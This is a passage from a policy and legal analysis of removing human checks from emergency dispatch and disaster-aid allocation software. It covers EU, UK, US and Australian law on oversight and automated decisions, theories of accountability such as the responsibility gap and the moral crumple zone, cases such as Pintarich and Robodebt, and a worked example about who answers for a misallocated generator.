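The second system closely resembles the one in the Copenhagen trial. If a European ambulance service used it, the system would have the same classification under the Act at stage 3, where dispatchers approve each recommendation, as at stage 5, where software acts within limits. The Act therefore gives the service little reason to keep a dispatcher who only clicks "approve".

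The two wildfire systems are harder to tell apart, because people make the final decision in both. They seem to differ in how much of the judgment the software has already made. To get the exemption, a developer must show that the commander weighs the risk data, and a rule in the manual that a commander must confirm isn't enough.

The draft places transcription software outside point 5(d) on the ground that it doesn't evaluate the call. This exclusion is convenient for developers but questionable. If the software transcribes "15 Mill Road" as "50 Mill Road", the ambulance goes to the wrong house, even if a dispatcher set the priority carefully.

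An agency can't avoid the rules by dividing a dispatcher's job among several programs. Under the draft guidelines, programs that together influence a decision count as one system, and the European Commission extends this to AI agents that work together. This sensibly addresses the problem, described earlier, that removing human checks can look safe when each removal is considered separately.

But the Act applies only to AI, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Software that releases water to shelters under a fixed rule would probably be excluded. An optimizer that chooses ambulances might be covered, because the Act's 2026 amendments include a category for AI based on search and optimization.

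### Whether Article 14 forbids full automation

Article 14 sets the Act's rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text in force since July 27, 2026. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions
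- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- halt the system in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve an allocation before it takes effect. Article 14 requires such approval only when software identifies someone remotely from a face or another biometric feature. At least two competent people must then normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The legislators evidently knew how to require approval of every result, but they didn't require it for systems that allocate ambulances.

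Stage 5 is therefore compatible with Article 14 if supervisors can see what the software is doing and stop it. It is doubtful whether Stage 6, where people only audit decisions afterwards, complies for emergency dispatch. A supervisor who can halt the whole class of decisions has a stop button but no practical way to override a particular dispatch. Reversing that dispatch a month later can't help the patient. The words "appropriate and proportionate" might allow more automation for a low-risk task.

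The power to intervene is of little use to a supervisor who has no time to judge each case. At the rate of London's New Year calls, a call arrives about every nine seconds, so one supervisor could lawfully stop any dispatch but could not judge whether to. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't set a number of decisions per person, so the nominal oversight that Green criticized remains possible.

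The "safe state" is also hard to define for dispatch. A machine tool is usually safe once it stops moving, but stopping a dispatch system leaves callers waiting, so its safe state has to include people or simpler software ready to take over the queue.

### Duties on the agency, and when they begin

Article 26 sets out what a "deployer", the organization that uses a high-risk system, must do. In the original wording, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the duties that matter most to an emergency agency are these:

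- Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- Monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Report serious incidents immediately to the provider and then to the authorities.
- Keep the system's logs for at least six months.
- Tell people when the system makes or assists in decisions about them.
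- If the agency is a public authority, refuse to use a system that isn't in the EU's register.

In October 1992, London's control room would have failed the first of these duties because its staff had no real way to refuse a proposal.

The duty to suspend assumes that a working fallback exists. An agency without the 50 reviewers in the earlier storm example would have to choose between breaking the law and leaving requests unanswered. Six months of logs is also too little for learning about rare disasters. A county hit by hurricanes in 2027 and 2029 could lawfully have deleted the first storm's logs before the second storm.

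None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027. Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A city that installs dispatch software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could run it for nearly three years before the requirements apply. A city that installs it a month later gets no grace period, which gives cities a reason to install before the deadline.

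One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and the rest remain under development. A developer who follows a published standard is legally presumed to comply, so until the others appear, developers are less certain what will count as effective oversight.

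### Decisions about individuals under the GDPR

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and doesn't depend on the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers decisions made by fixed rules as well as by AI. Refusing someone disaster aid has such an effect, and deciding that a caller can wait for an ambulance very probably does too.

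An organization may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. A public agency will usually need a law that authorizes the automation, because people don't sign contracts with an ambulance service and a frightened caller cannot consent freely.

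The GDPR sets even stricter conditions for health data. Solely automated decisions may use it only with explicit consent or where a law permits this for a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. Nearly every medical call contains health data, so a European ambulance service probably needs specific legislation before it can let software rank callers without human involvement. For medical calls, the GDPR therefore restricts full automation more than Article 14 does.

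Adding a nominal reviewer may not be enough to avoid Article 22 either. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would owe her the protections of Article 22, since the bank had not calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

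If a contractor scores emergency calls and a dispatcher sends ambulances in the order of the scores, then by the same reasoning the score could be the decision, even though a person carries it out. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Copenhagen's dispatchers, who often disregarded alerts, were plainly deciding for themselves. Dispatchers who followed 99 percent of scores might have followed them blindly, or might have checked each one and agreed with it. An agency would therefore need records of how dispatchers reached their decisions, as well as how often they agreed with the scores.

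### Why most requests between agencies fall outside

A county asking for generators is not an individual, so Article 22 of the GDPR gives it no right to a human decision. Point 5(a) of Annex III to the AI Act is also limited to individuals. By the reasoning applied to companies' cost claims, point 5(a) would also not cover software that assesses one government's claim for repayment from another.

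If software wrongly refuses an ambulance to a caller, that caller may have a right to contest the decision. But if it wrongly refuses a generator to a nursing home, 80 residents may be in danger, and none of them can demand that a person review the decision, because it was about equipment. A large county on an ordinary day can protest more effectively than a frightened caller, because its officials can telephone the state, and this is a possible defense of the rule. The defense is weaker for a two-person county office that has lost its phones.

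One exception is point 5(d), which covers dispatching crews whether or not an individual called, so software that recommends wildfire crews is high-risk. Generators and bottled water probably don't count as "emergency first response services", but each member state decides which services do. Another exception is a request to fly a named dialysis patient out of a flooded town, because the decision is about an individual even if the county sends the request.

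### The British approach

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, which prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which takes effect in stages, generally permits them, provided the organization tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

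The 2025 Act keeps a stricter rule for decisions based on health data and other sensitive information, so it gives an ambulance service much less freedom to automate than a council paying flood grants. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". At stage 4, a grant that goes through because the veto period ended before anyone read the file would surely count as automated. It is less clear whether approvals count as automated when an official opens sixty files in an hour and approves them all.

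Under this arrangement, most families seeking household aid could get money without waiting for a reviewer, and staff could spend their time on refusals. But it works only if refused families learn that they can ask for a person to review the decision, and FEMA's confusing letters show that they may not.

### Federal rules in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. For federal agencies, the nearest is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services.

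The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. Agencies must also give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements. The memorandum therefore allows automation under conditions that include both human intervention and human review on request.

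M-25-21 binds FEMA but not a county's 911 center. It is also easier to change than a statute. It replaced a memorandum that the previous administration had issued a year earlier, and a later administration could replace it.

Appeals over disaster aid have a firmer basis in the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. Applicants have 60 days after receiving a decision to appeal it, and the government must decide the appeal within 90 days of receiving it. The rules must provide for fair and impartial consideration, and the Act implies that a designated federal official administers the appeals. FEMA could let software make the first decision, but having the same software decide the appeal would be hard to reconcile with the requirement of fairness and impartiality.

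These deadlines suit a dispute over repair money better than an urgent need. A family that takes the full 60 days to find its papers and then waits the full 90 gets its answer five months after the refusal. An appeal can keep a wrong refusal from becoming final, but it can't replace a check meant to get people food this week.

### Signatures that commit money

The Emergency Management Assistance Compact among American states covers a request for aid only if one state's authorized representative makes it to another's. The request may be oral, but the state making it must confirm it in writing within 30 days. The lending state may hold back whatever it needs to protect its own residents.

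Software could write the request, find a lender and estimate the cost. The authorized representatives must still agree, because their agreement brings the compact's terms on repayment and legal protection into effect. They can sometimes sign after mobilization, as Florida's procedure allows.

Federal help has similar rules. In a mission assignment, FEMA orders another federal agency to do a particular task. For example, it might order the Army Corps of Engineers to install generators. When the work is direct help to a state, state and FEMA officials both sign for it, since the state may owe part of the cost. The state must also explain why it and its local governments can't do the work or hire someone to do it. An automated state center could assemble that explanation, but it couldn't commit the state to paying its share on its own authority.

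An official might be able to sign once, in advance, for every request within stated limits, much as the fire chiefs around Phoenix did when they agreed to automatic aid. This model is promising for spending because an official can understand and approve a budget, a list of goods and a daily cap beforehand. Whether such a signature binds a state under the compact depends on how the law attributes a computer's act to the official who authorized it.

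### State laws on government AI

New York's LOADinG Act, which the governor signed in December 2024, originally barred state agencies from using automated systems for public benefits, or for decisions materially affecting people's safety or welfare, without continuing and meaningful human review. That wording would have ruled out stage 6 for household aid and put stage 5 in doubt. The legislature amended the law early in 2025 and shifted its emphasis toward an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of hiring tools. Many summaries still repeat the 2024 wording, so they are unreliable on what New York agencies may do now.

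Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 takes a lighter approach, requiring a risk-management policy where AI controls a critical infrastructure facility. The law could cover a water plant's control system, but it probably doesn't cover software that only allocates generators among water plants, because that software doesn't run the plants.

### The law on each check

The table applies the rules above to each check. "Silent" means that these rules neither forbid removing the check nor set conditions for removing it, although budget laws, contracts and local rules still may. Several of the rules changed in 2025 or 2026, so an agency should confirm the current text before acting on any entry.

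| Check | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank fields and the sender's authority | Silent | Silent | Silent on who reads the form, but interstate requests must come from an authorized representative |
| Duplicate requests | Silent, unless merging emergency calls affects their priority | Silent, unless a merger denies an individual help | Silent for most requests |
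| Need and description of equipment | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Exhausted local resources | Silent | Silent | Conditions it: a state seeking direct federal help must explain why it can't do the work |
| Ranking during a shortage | Conditions it for emergency crews from December 2027; silent for most equipment | Silent, unless the ranking is of individuals | Conditions it for federal agencies' high-impact AI |
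| Matching equipment to a request | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Cost approval | Silent | Silent | Forbids removing the authorized officials' agreement to interstate aid and mission assignments |
| Urgency of an emergency call | Conditions it, and forbids full automation with health data unless a legal exception applies | Conditions it, with a stricter rule for health data | Conditions it for federal agencies; silent for local 911 centers |
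| Choice of ambulance | Conditions it from December 2027, and sooner where the GDPR applies | Conditions it where the decision significantly affects an individual | Conditions it for federal agencies; silent for local 911 centers |
| Household payments and refusals | Conditions it: a legal basis and safeguards now, AI Act duties from December 2027 | Conditions it: notice, human intervention and a right to contest | Conditions it: a right of appeal, plus M-25-21 for high-impact AI |
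| Confirmation of a flood trigger | Silent, if the trigger neither dispatches crews nor assesses individuals | Silent | Silent |

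## Who answers for a fully automated decision

Laws that allow an agency to remove a human check seldom specify who must explain the software's decisions. When a reviewer refused a county's request, the county could call that reviewer. The county still needs someone to call if software refuses the request, and the agency should name that person before the first refusal.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences ranging from fines to bad publicity. The forum can be a legislature, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a citizens' group, and each applies its own standards. Publishing the allocation software's code would not be enough to establish accountability,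 because openness alone doesn't oblige anyone to answer a forum's questions.

The accountable official is the named office-holder who must explain a decision and bear its consequences. People often confuse accountability with causing harm, moral blame or legal liability, but it requires none of them, and the official may have to defend an allocation that was sound, lawful and harmless. The other three also differ from one another. A truck driver who takes the last generator to the wrong site because the dispatch sheet has the wrong address helps to cause the harm but hardly deserves blame, since moral blame depends on what someone knew and could have done. Legal liability depends on whether a court can make someone pay or punish them, and a careless agency may escape it through an immunity.

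### Whether automation leaves a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that some machines leave nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible for what they do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's action only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
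2. With a conventional machine, somebody has that control. The programmer can inspect and correct every line, and the manual tells the operator what to expect.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it has more information than they do, acts too fast or would cost too much to watch.
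5. Society can't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the work.

He concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of actions to be responsible for them. In one of his examples, elevators that learn a building's traffic patterns leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevators had adjusted their own settings after installation.

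Much of the software used in emergency allocation falls outside this argument. If a fixed rule sends water to the wrong shelter, premise 2 applies, and Matthias would hold the programmer responsible for the error. A language-model agent is closer to the elevators in his example. Even if the model doesn't change between updates, its developers can't tell by inspecting it how it will handle an unusual request.

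Premises 4 and 5 are weaker for an emergency agency. People reviewed generator requests before the software arrived, and they could keep reviewing requests for the last available generator. If the agency ends that review because it costs too much, an official has weighed the cost and accepted the risk. Other people set the operating limits, read the audits and kept the system running. They could know that about one request in 100 would go wrong, though not which clinic would lose out.

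Matthias doesn't accept statistical knowledge of this kind as an answer, because it can't guarantee that the machine won't err. But people regularly answer for known risks whose victims they can't identify. A fire chief who closes a station must defend the slower responses, although nobody can say which house will burn. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate matter. When an agency removes a check, its decision to do so is the main thing to examine.

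Even if this reply is right, nobody may be to blame for some harms. If officials tested the software carefully and published the risk, perhaps nobody deserves blame for what happened to the clinic. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of some faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. But somebody can still explain why the agency took the risk. Although control matters for blame, Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't include it.

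Dcruz and colleagues pass over this difference when they apply the argument to disaster management. They argue that it is unreasonable to hold the people involved fully accountable for the errors of unpredictable AI. Their own system divides each decision into levels so that people can trace it, which would make the decision easier to account for. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) discusses responsibility for learning robots in terms of policies for assigning it. An agency can adopt such a policy before anything goes wrong.

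A more practical obstacle is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to tell who should answer for it. One person may have chosen the weights, another connected the stock data, and a third approved an update. Two of them may have since left. Bovens says whoever reviews the decision can hold the organization responsible as a whole, start with its head and work down, hold every member responsible, or judge each person by their own contribution. Holding every member responsible is rarely fair outside small groups that decide together. An emergency agency could sensibly combine the other three by paying compensation itself, having its head explain the decision to the public, and disciplining individuals only for what they did.

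### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported the accident as human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite repeated trouble with the filter that clogged and started the accident.

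In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognize her, and a braking system that might have stopped the car was off. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later did not charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The driver bore some responsibility, since investigators found that she had probably been streaming a television show, but Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that usually needs no help, which people do badly.

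A nominal reviewer, such as an official who approves sixty requests in an hour, is in a similar position, as Green warned. If a wrong release harms someone, managers, the vendor and whoever set the staffing level can point to the person who signed. Removing that reviewer and naming the official who authorized the software may improve accountability. Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* argues for a trusted human presence in emergency management and compares it to an airline captain whom passengers expect to see. The comparison holds only if the reviewer, like the captain, has the instruments and authority to take over.

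Blame can also move the other way, as when Stanford officials attributed their vaccine list to an algorithm, although people had written its formula.

### When a computer's decision is the official's own

Australia's social security law lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The law treats each decision as the department head's own, so the department head remains responsible for it and a person refused a payment knows whose decision to challenge. The Migration Act has a similar provision for the immigration minister, who may also substitute a more favorable decision if the program wasn't working correctly. If a statute gives a power to a named office-holder without such a provision, a court may doubt whether software can exercise that power.

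The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without one. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some details into a system that produced standard letters and sent the resulting letter without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, a figure that included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

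The tax office later said it had never decided to cancel the interest, and in May 2016 it canceled only part of it. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), Pintarich argued that the May decision was invalid because the office had already used its power. The officer testified that he had not known the letter would include interest. Accountants Daily reports that the system did not let him change the letter's text or the interest calculation.

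Two of the three judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision to cancel the interest needed both a conclusion and an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion. The two judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favored Pintarich and that the result might seem unfair, but they thought such cases would be rare.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought a court should ask whether the agency had acted within its normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise an agency could send a letter, wait for someone to rely on it, and then withdraw it by pointing to what an officer had been thinking. He expected such cases to become more common as people and software shared more decisions, and argued that the legal concept of a decision must include those made without human thought. He cited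 an early example, a 2011 law on business names that treats a program's decision as the agency's. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear an appeal.

The ruling doesn't establish that computers can't make decisions. The majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue. Pintarich's lawyers also argued that the tax office had made a contract, or had to honor its letter because he relied on it, but they raised these arguments too late and the majority didn't rule on them. Emergency agencies should still take the case seriously. Suppose a state's system tells a clinic that a generator is coming, and the clinic cancels a rental. If the state then sends the generator elsewhere and argues that nobody had decided anything, the clinic is left without either machine. Kerr's test would protect the clinic better. A statute on computer decisions might not help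 if, as in Pintarich's case, an officer started the process and the software only wrote the message.

### Robodebt

Attributing a computer's decisions to an official doesn't make them lawful. Australia's social security law already had a provision attributing computer decisions to an official when the government introduced the debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt in 2015. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then spent the other half on benefits and correctly reported no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 while receiving benefits.

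Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, often by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government conceded in a 2019 court case that averaging alone could not establish a debt. A judge later put the unlawful claims against some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis, but the proposal to Cabinet did not disclose this. Tribunal members repeatedly overturned debts based on averaging, but their rulings never reached anyone who was obliged to stop the scheme. The department neither appealed nor changed the method, and because the tribunal did not publish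 the rulings, other people with the same kind of debt could not learn from them.

Consequences for individuals came late. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct, but it couldn't penalize those who had left. The country's anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate the people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

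Holmes also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted both, at least in principle, and began consulting on the framework in November 2024. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and Parliament revived a council that monitors administrative decisions for systemic problems. From December 10, 2026, privacy law requires organizations to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they automate using personal information. They will still need someone to answer people's questions about those decisions.

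### Immunity for disaster decisions in the United States

American law protects many disaster decisions from lawsuits. Under the Stafford Act, the federal government is not liable for how it performs, or fails to perform, a "discretionary function" in disaster relief. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, has a similar exception. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court set out a two-step test for applying this exception. A court first asks whether the employee had a choice, and there is no choice if a statute, regulation or policy prescribes a specific action. It then asks whether the choice was the kind that involves policy.

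After Hurricane Katrina, relatives of people who died in New Orleans argued that the national response plan required the government to provide food, water and medical help. In *Freeman v. United States* (2009), a federal appeals court found the government immune because the plan let officials decide how to use scarce resources.

The immunity may still cover software that applies a fixed rule, even though such software makes no choice in the ordinary sense. The result probably depends on where the harm came from. The table applies the test by inference, since neither case involved software.

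| Source of the harm | Choice involved | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Officials chose weights that favor shelters, and the software applied them correctly | A policy choice, made earlier | Immune |
| The software departed from a mandatory ranking rule | None, because the rule prescribed a different allocation | Immunity doubtful |
| The software used stock data older than a mandatory limit | None, because the rule prohibited it | Immunity doubtful |
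| Officials set no limit on the age of data | Arguably a choice, but perhaps a technical one | Uncertain |

Precise operating limits make software safer and its errors easier to prove, but an agency that sets them may lose its immunity, so its lawyers may prefer vague guidance. A legislature could remove this incentive to be vague by providing compensation for breaches of operating limits without requiring proof of negligence.

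Without immunity, the government is liable only if the claimant proves negligence under state law. State and county agencies have their own immunities, many of them broad. The Emergency Management Assistance Compact protects officers who act in good faith, a test that is harder to apply to software than to people. Even complete immunity blocks only lawsuits, so a legislature or an auditor can still demand an explanation.

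### Dividing the roles

The division of responsibility proposed below gives each task to someone with the power to do it, because an official who answers for software but can't stop it is another moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

| Task | Accountable official | Power the official needs | Who asks the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize removal of a check | Head of the agency | To refuse, limit or reverse it | Legislature |
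| Set the value weights | Elected body, or an official it appoints | To change the weights in public | Voters and affected groups |
| Own each source of data | Manager of the warehouse, fleet or registry | To correct the data or withdraw it | Head of the agency |
| Monitor results | Auditor outside the automation program | To see every record and pause a class | Legislature's audit office |
| Hear appeals | Someone who neither set the weights nor runs the software | To change an allocation immediately | Court or tribunal |

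The engineer who installs the software shouldn't set the weights by default, which can easily happen when a settings page requires a number. The auditor shouldn't report to the manager whose budget depends on the savings. A county office of one or two people can't separate these roles, so a neighboring county or the state would have to monitor the software and hear appeals. Appeals about equipment also need a phone line that someone answers within minutes, because a clinic without power can't wait 90 days for a ruling.

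The people accountable for an automated system need enough information to oversee it. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry found that accountability at the London Ambulance Service looked secure on paper, but its board neither received nor sought enough information to do its job. The project team had not shown the board the references that raised doubts about the main contractor. An agency's head should therefore see audit results and overturned decisions directly, not only a manager's summary of them.

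The vendor answers to the agency under a contract, which should require it to:

- announce each change to the software in advance, with test results for every request class
- report serious faults within hours, including faults that other customers find
- provide support at any hour during a declared disaster
- keep old versions, so that investigators can rerun a past decision
- hand over complete logs and make its engineers available to an inquiry, even after the contract ends

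If a vendor charges $80,000 a year and caps its liability at one year's fees, the agency must cover $2.92 million of a $3 million claim. A new European Union directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim from its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Neither a contract nor a product claim relieves the agency of its duty to explain why it used the software.

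### What a decision record must hold

A later inquiry needs to reconstruct what the software had in front of it, what it could have done instead and who could have intervened. For each allocation, the record should therefore hold:

- the original request, and the version of it that the software extracted
- every piece of data used, with its source and the time of its last update
- the versions of the software, weights and operating limits in force, and who approved them
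- the score of every competing request, including those that got nothing
- the estimated chance of error and the threshold for referring the case to a person
- every alarm, who received it, when they opened it and what else was waiting for them
- the order sent, any later change, and what happened to each requester

Records often omit the losing requests. If the log lists only the shelter that received a generator, nobody can tell that a clinic came second. The system should also add corrections as new entries and keep the original entries, which Florida's activity logs don't do.

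For a language-model agent, the record must also include the full instructions, the results of each tool it used and its exact output, because running it again may give a different answer. An explanation the model writes afterwards cannot replace this record, since it may not match what produced the decision. Access to medical details in these records needs to be restricted, but privacy does not justify deleting them before an inquiry can begin.

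### The last generator

Suppose a state has one generator left at 9:40 p.m., and both a shelter and a dialysis clinic need it. Software gives each request the two scores it had in the earlier ranking example, and the state's published rule weights danger at 70 percent.

| Request | Danger | Number of people | Score, danger weighted 70% | Score, danger weighted 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis clinic | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
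| Shelter | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

If a clinic should get a generator under the published rule but the software sends it to a shelter, investigators can rerun the case from the decision record, correcting one thing at a time until the clinic ranks first.

Investigators might find that the software used a weight of 40 percent. If somebody typed the wrong number, that person must explain the mistake, and the agency's head must explain why no test caught it. If the elected body had deliberately adopted 40 percent, the software would have applied the state's policy correctly, and the members who chose the weight would have to defend it to the clinic's patients. Calling the result a software error would let them avoid doing so.

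Stale data makes the clinic's danger score wrong, even though the weight is right. Suppose the clinic's own generator was running at 5 p.m. and failed at 7, but the state never received the updated status. The software scores the danger at 3 instead of 8, and the clinic's total falls to 3.0. The manager responsible for the status feed must explain why it stopped. If the operating limits allowed data nearly five hours old, the agency's head has more to explain than the manager. If they set a limit of one hour and the software ignored it, the software is at fault.

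A fault may also occur after the scoring. The record might show that the clinic scored 6.5 and the shelter 5.9, but that the system then ordered the generator sent to the shelter. The vendor must explain the fault to the agency, and the agency must explain it to the clinic, so that the clinic's director doesn't have to negotiate with a software company to learn why the power stayed off. If an update introduced the fault, whoever accepted the update must show what testing they did.

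In the last version, the software raised an alarm at 9:31 because two life-threatening requests were competing for one machine, and the duty supervisor never opened the alarm. If it was the only alarm on the screen, the supervisor has a lot to explain. But if 60 alarms had arrived in the past hour and each took five minutes to assess, the supervisor could have dealt with only 12. The official who decided that one supervisor was enough should then answer first. A report that blamed the supervisor would repeat the mistake of early coverage of Three Mile Island, which blamed the plant's operators.

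There may be more than one cause. If the data were stale and the supervisor had time to read the alarm, correcting either failure would have sent the generator to the clinic. The data manager and the supervisor must then both answer for the decision, and neither is excused by the other's failure.

The clinic needs help before anyone knows the cause, so that night the agency's head should find another generator or arrange to move the patients, tell the clinic what has happened, and preserve the records. Suppose the investigators later find that every part of the system worked, and that the clinic's own generator failed a minute after the truck reached the shelter. Nobody would deserve blame, but the agency's head would still owe the clinic an explanation of why the state had only one generator left.
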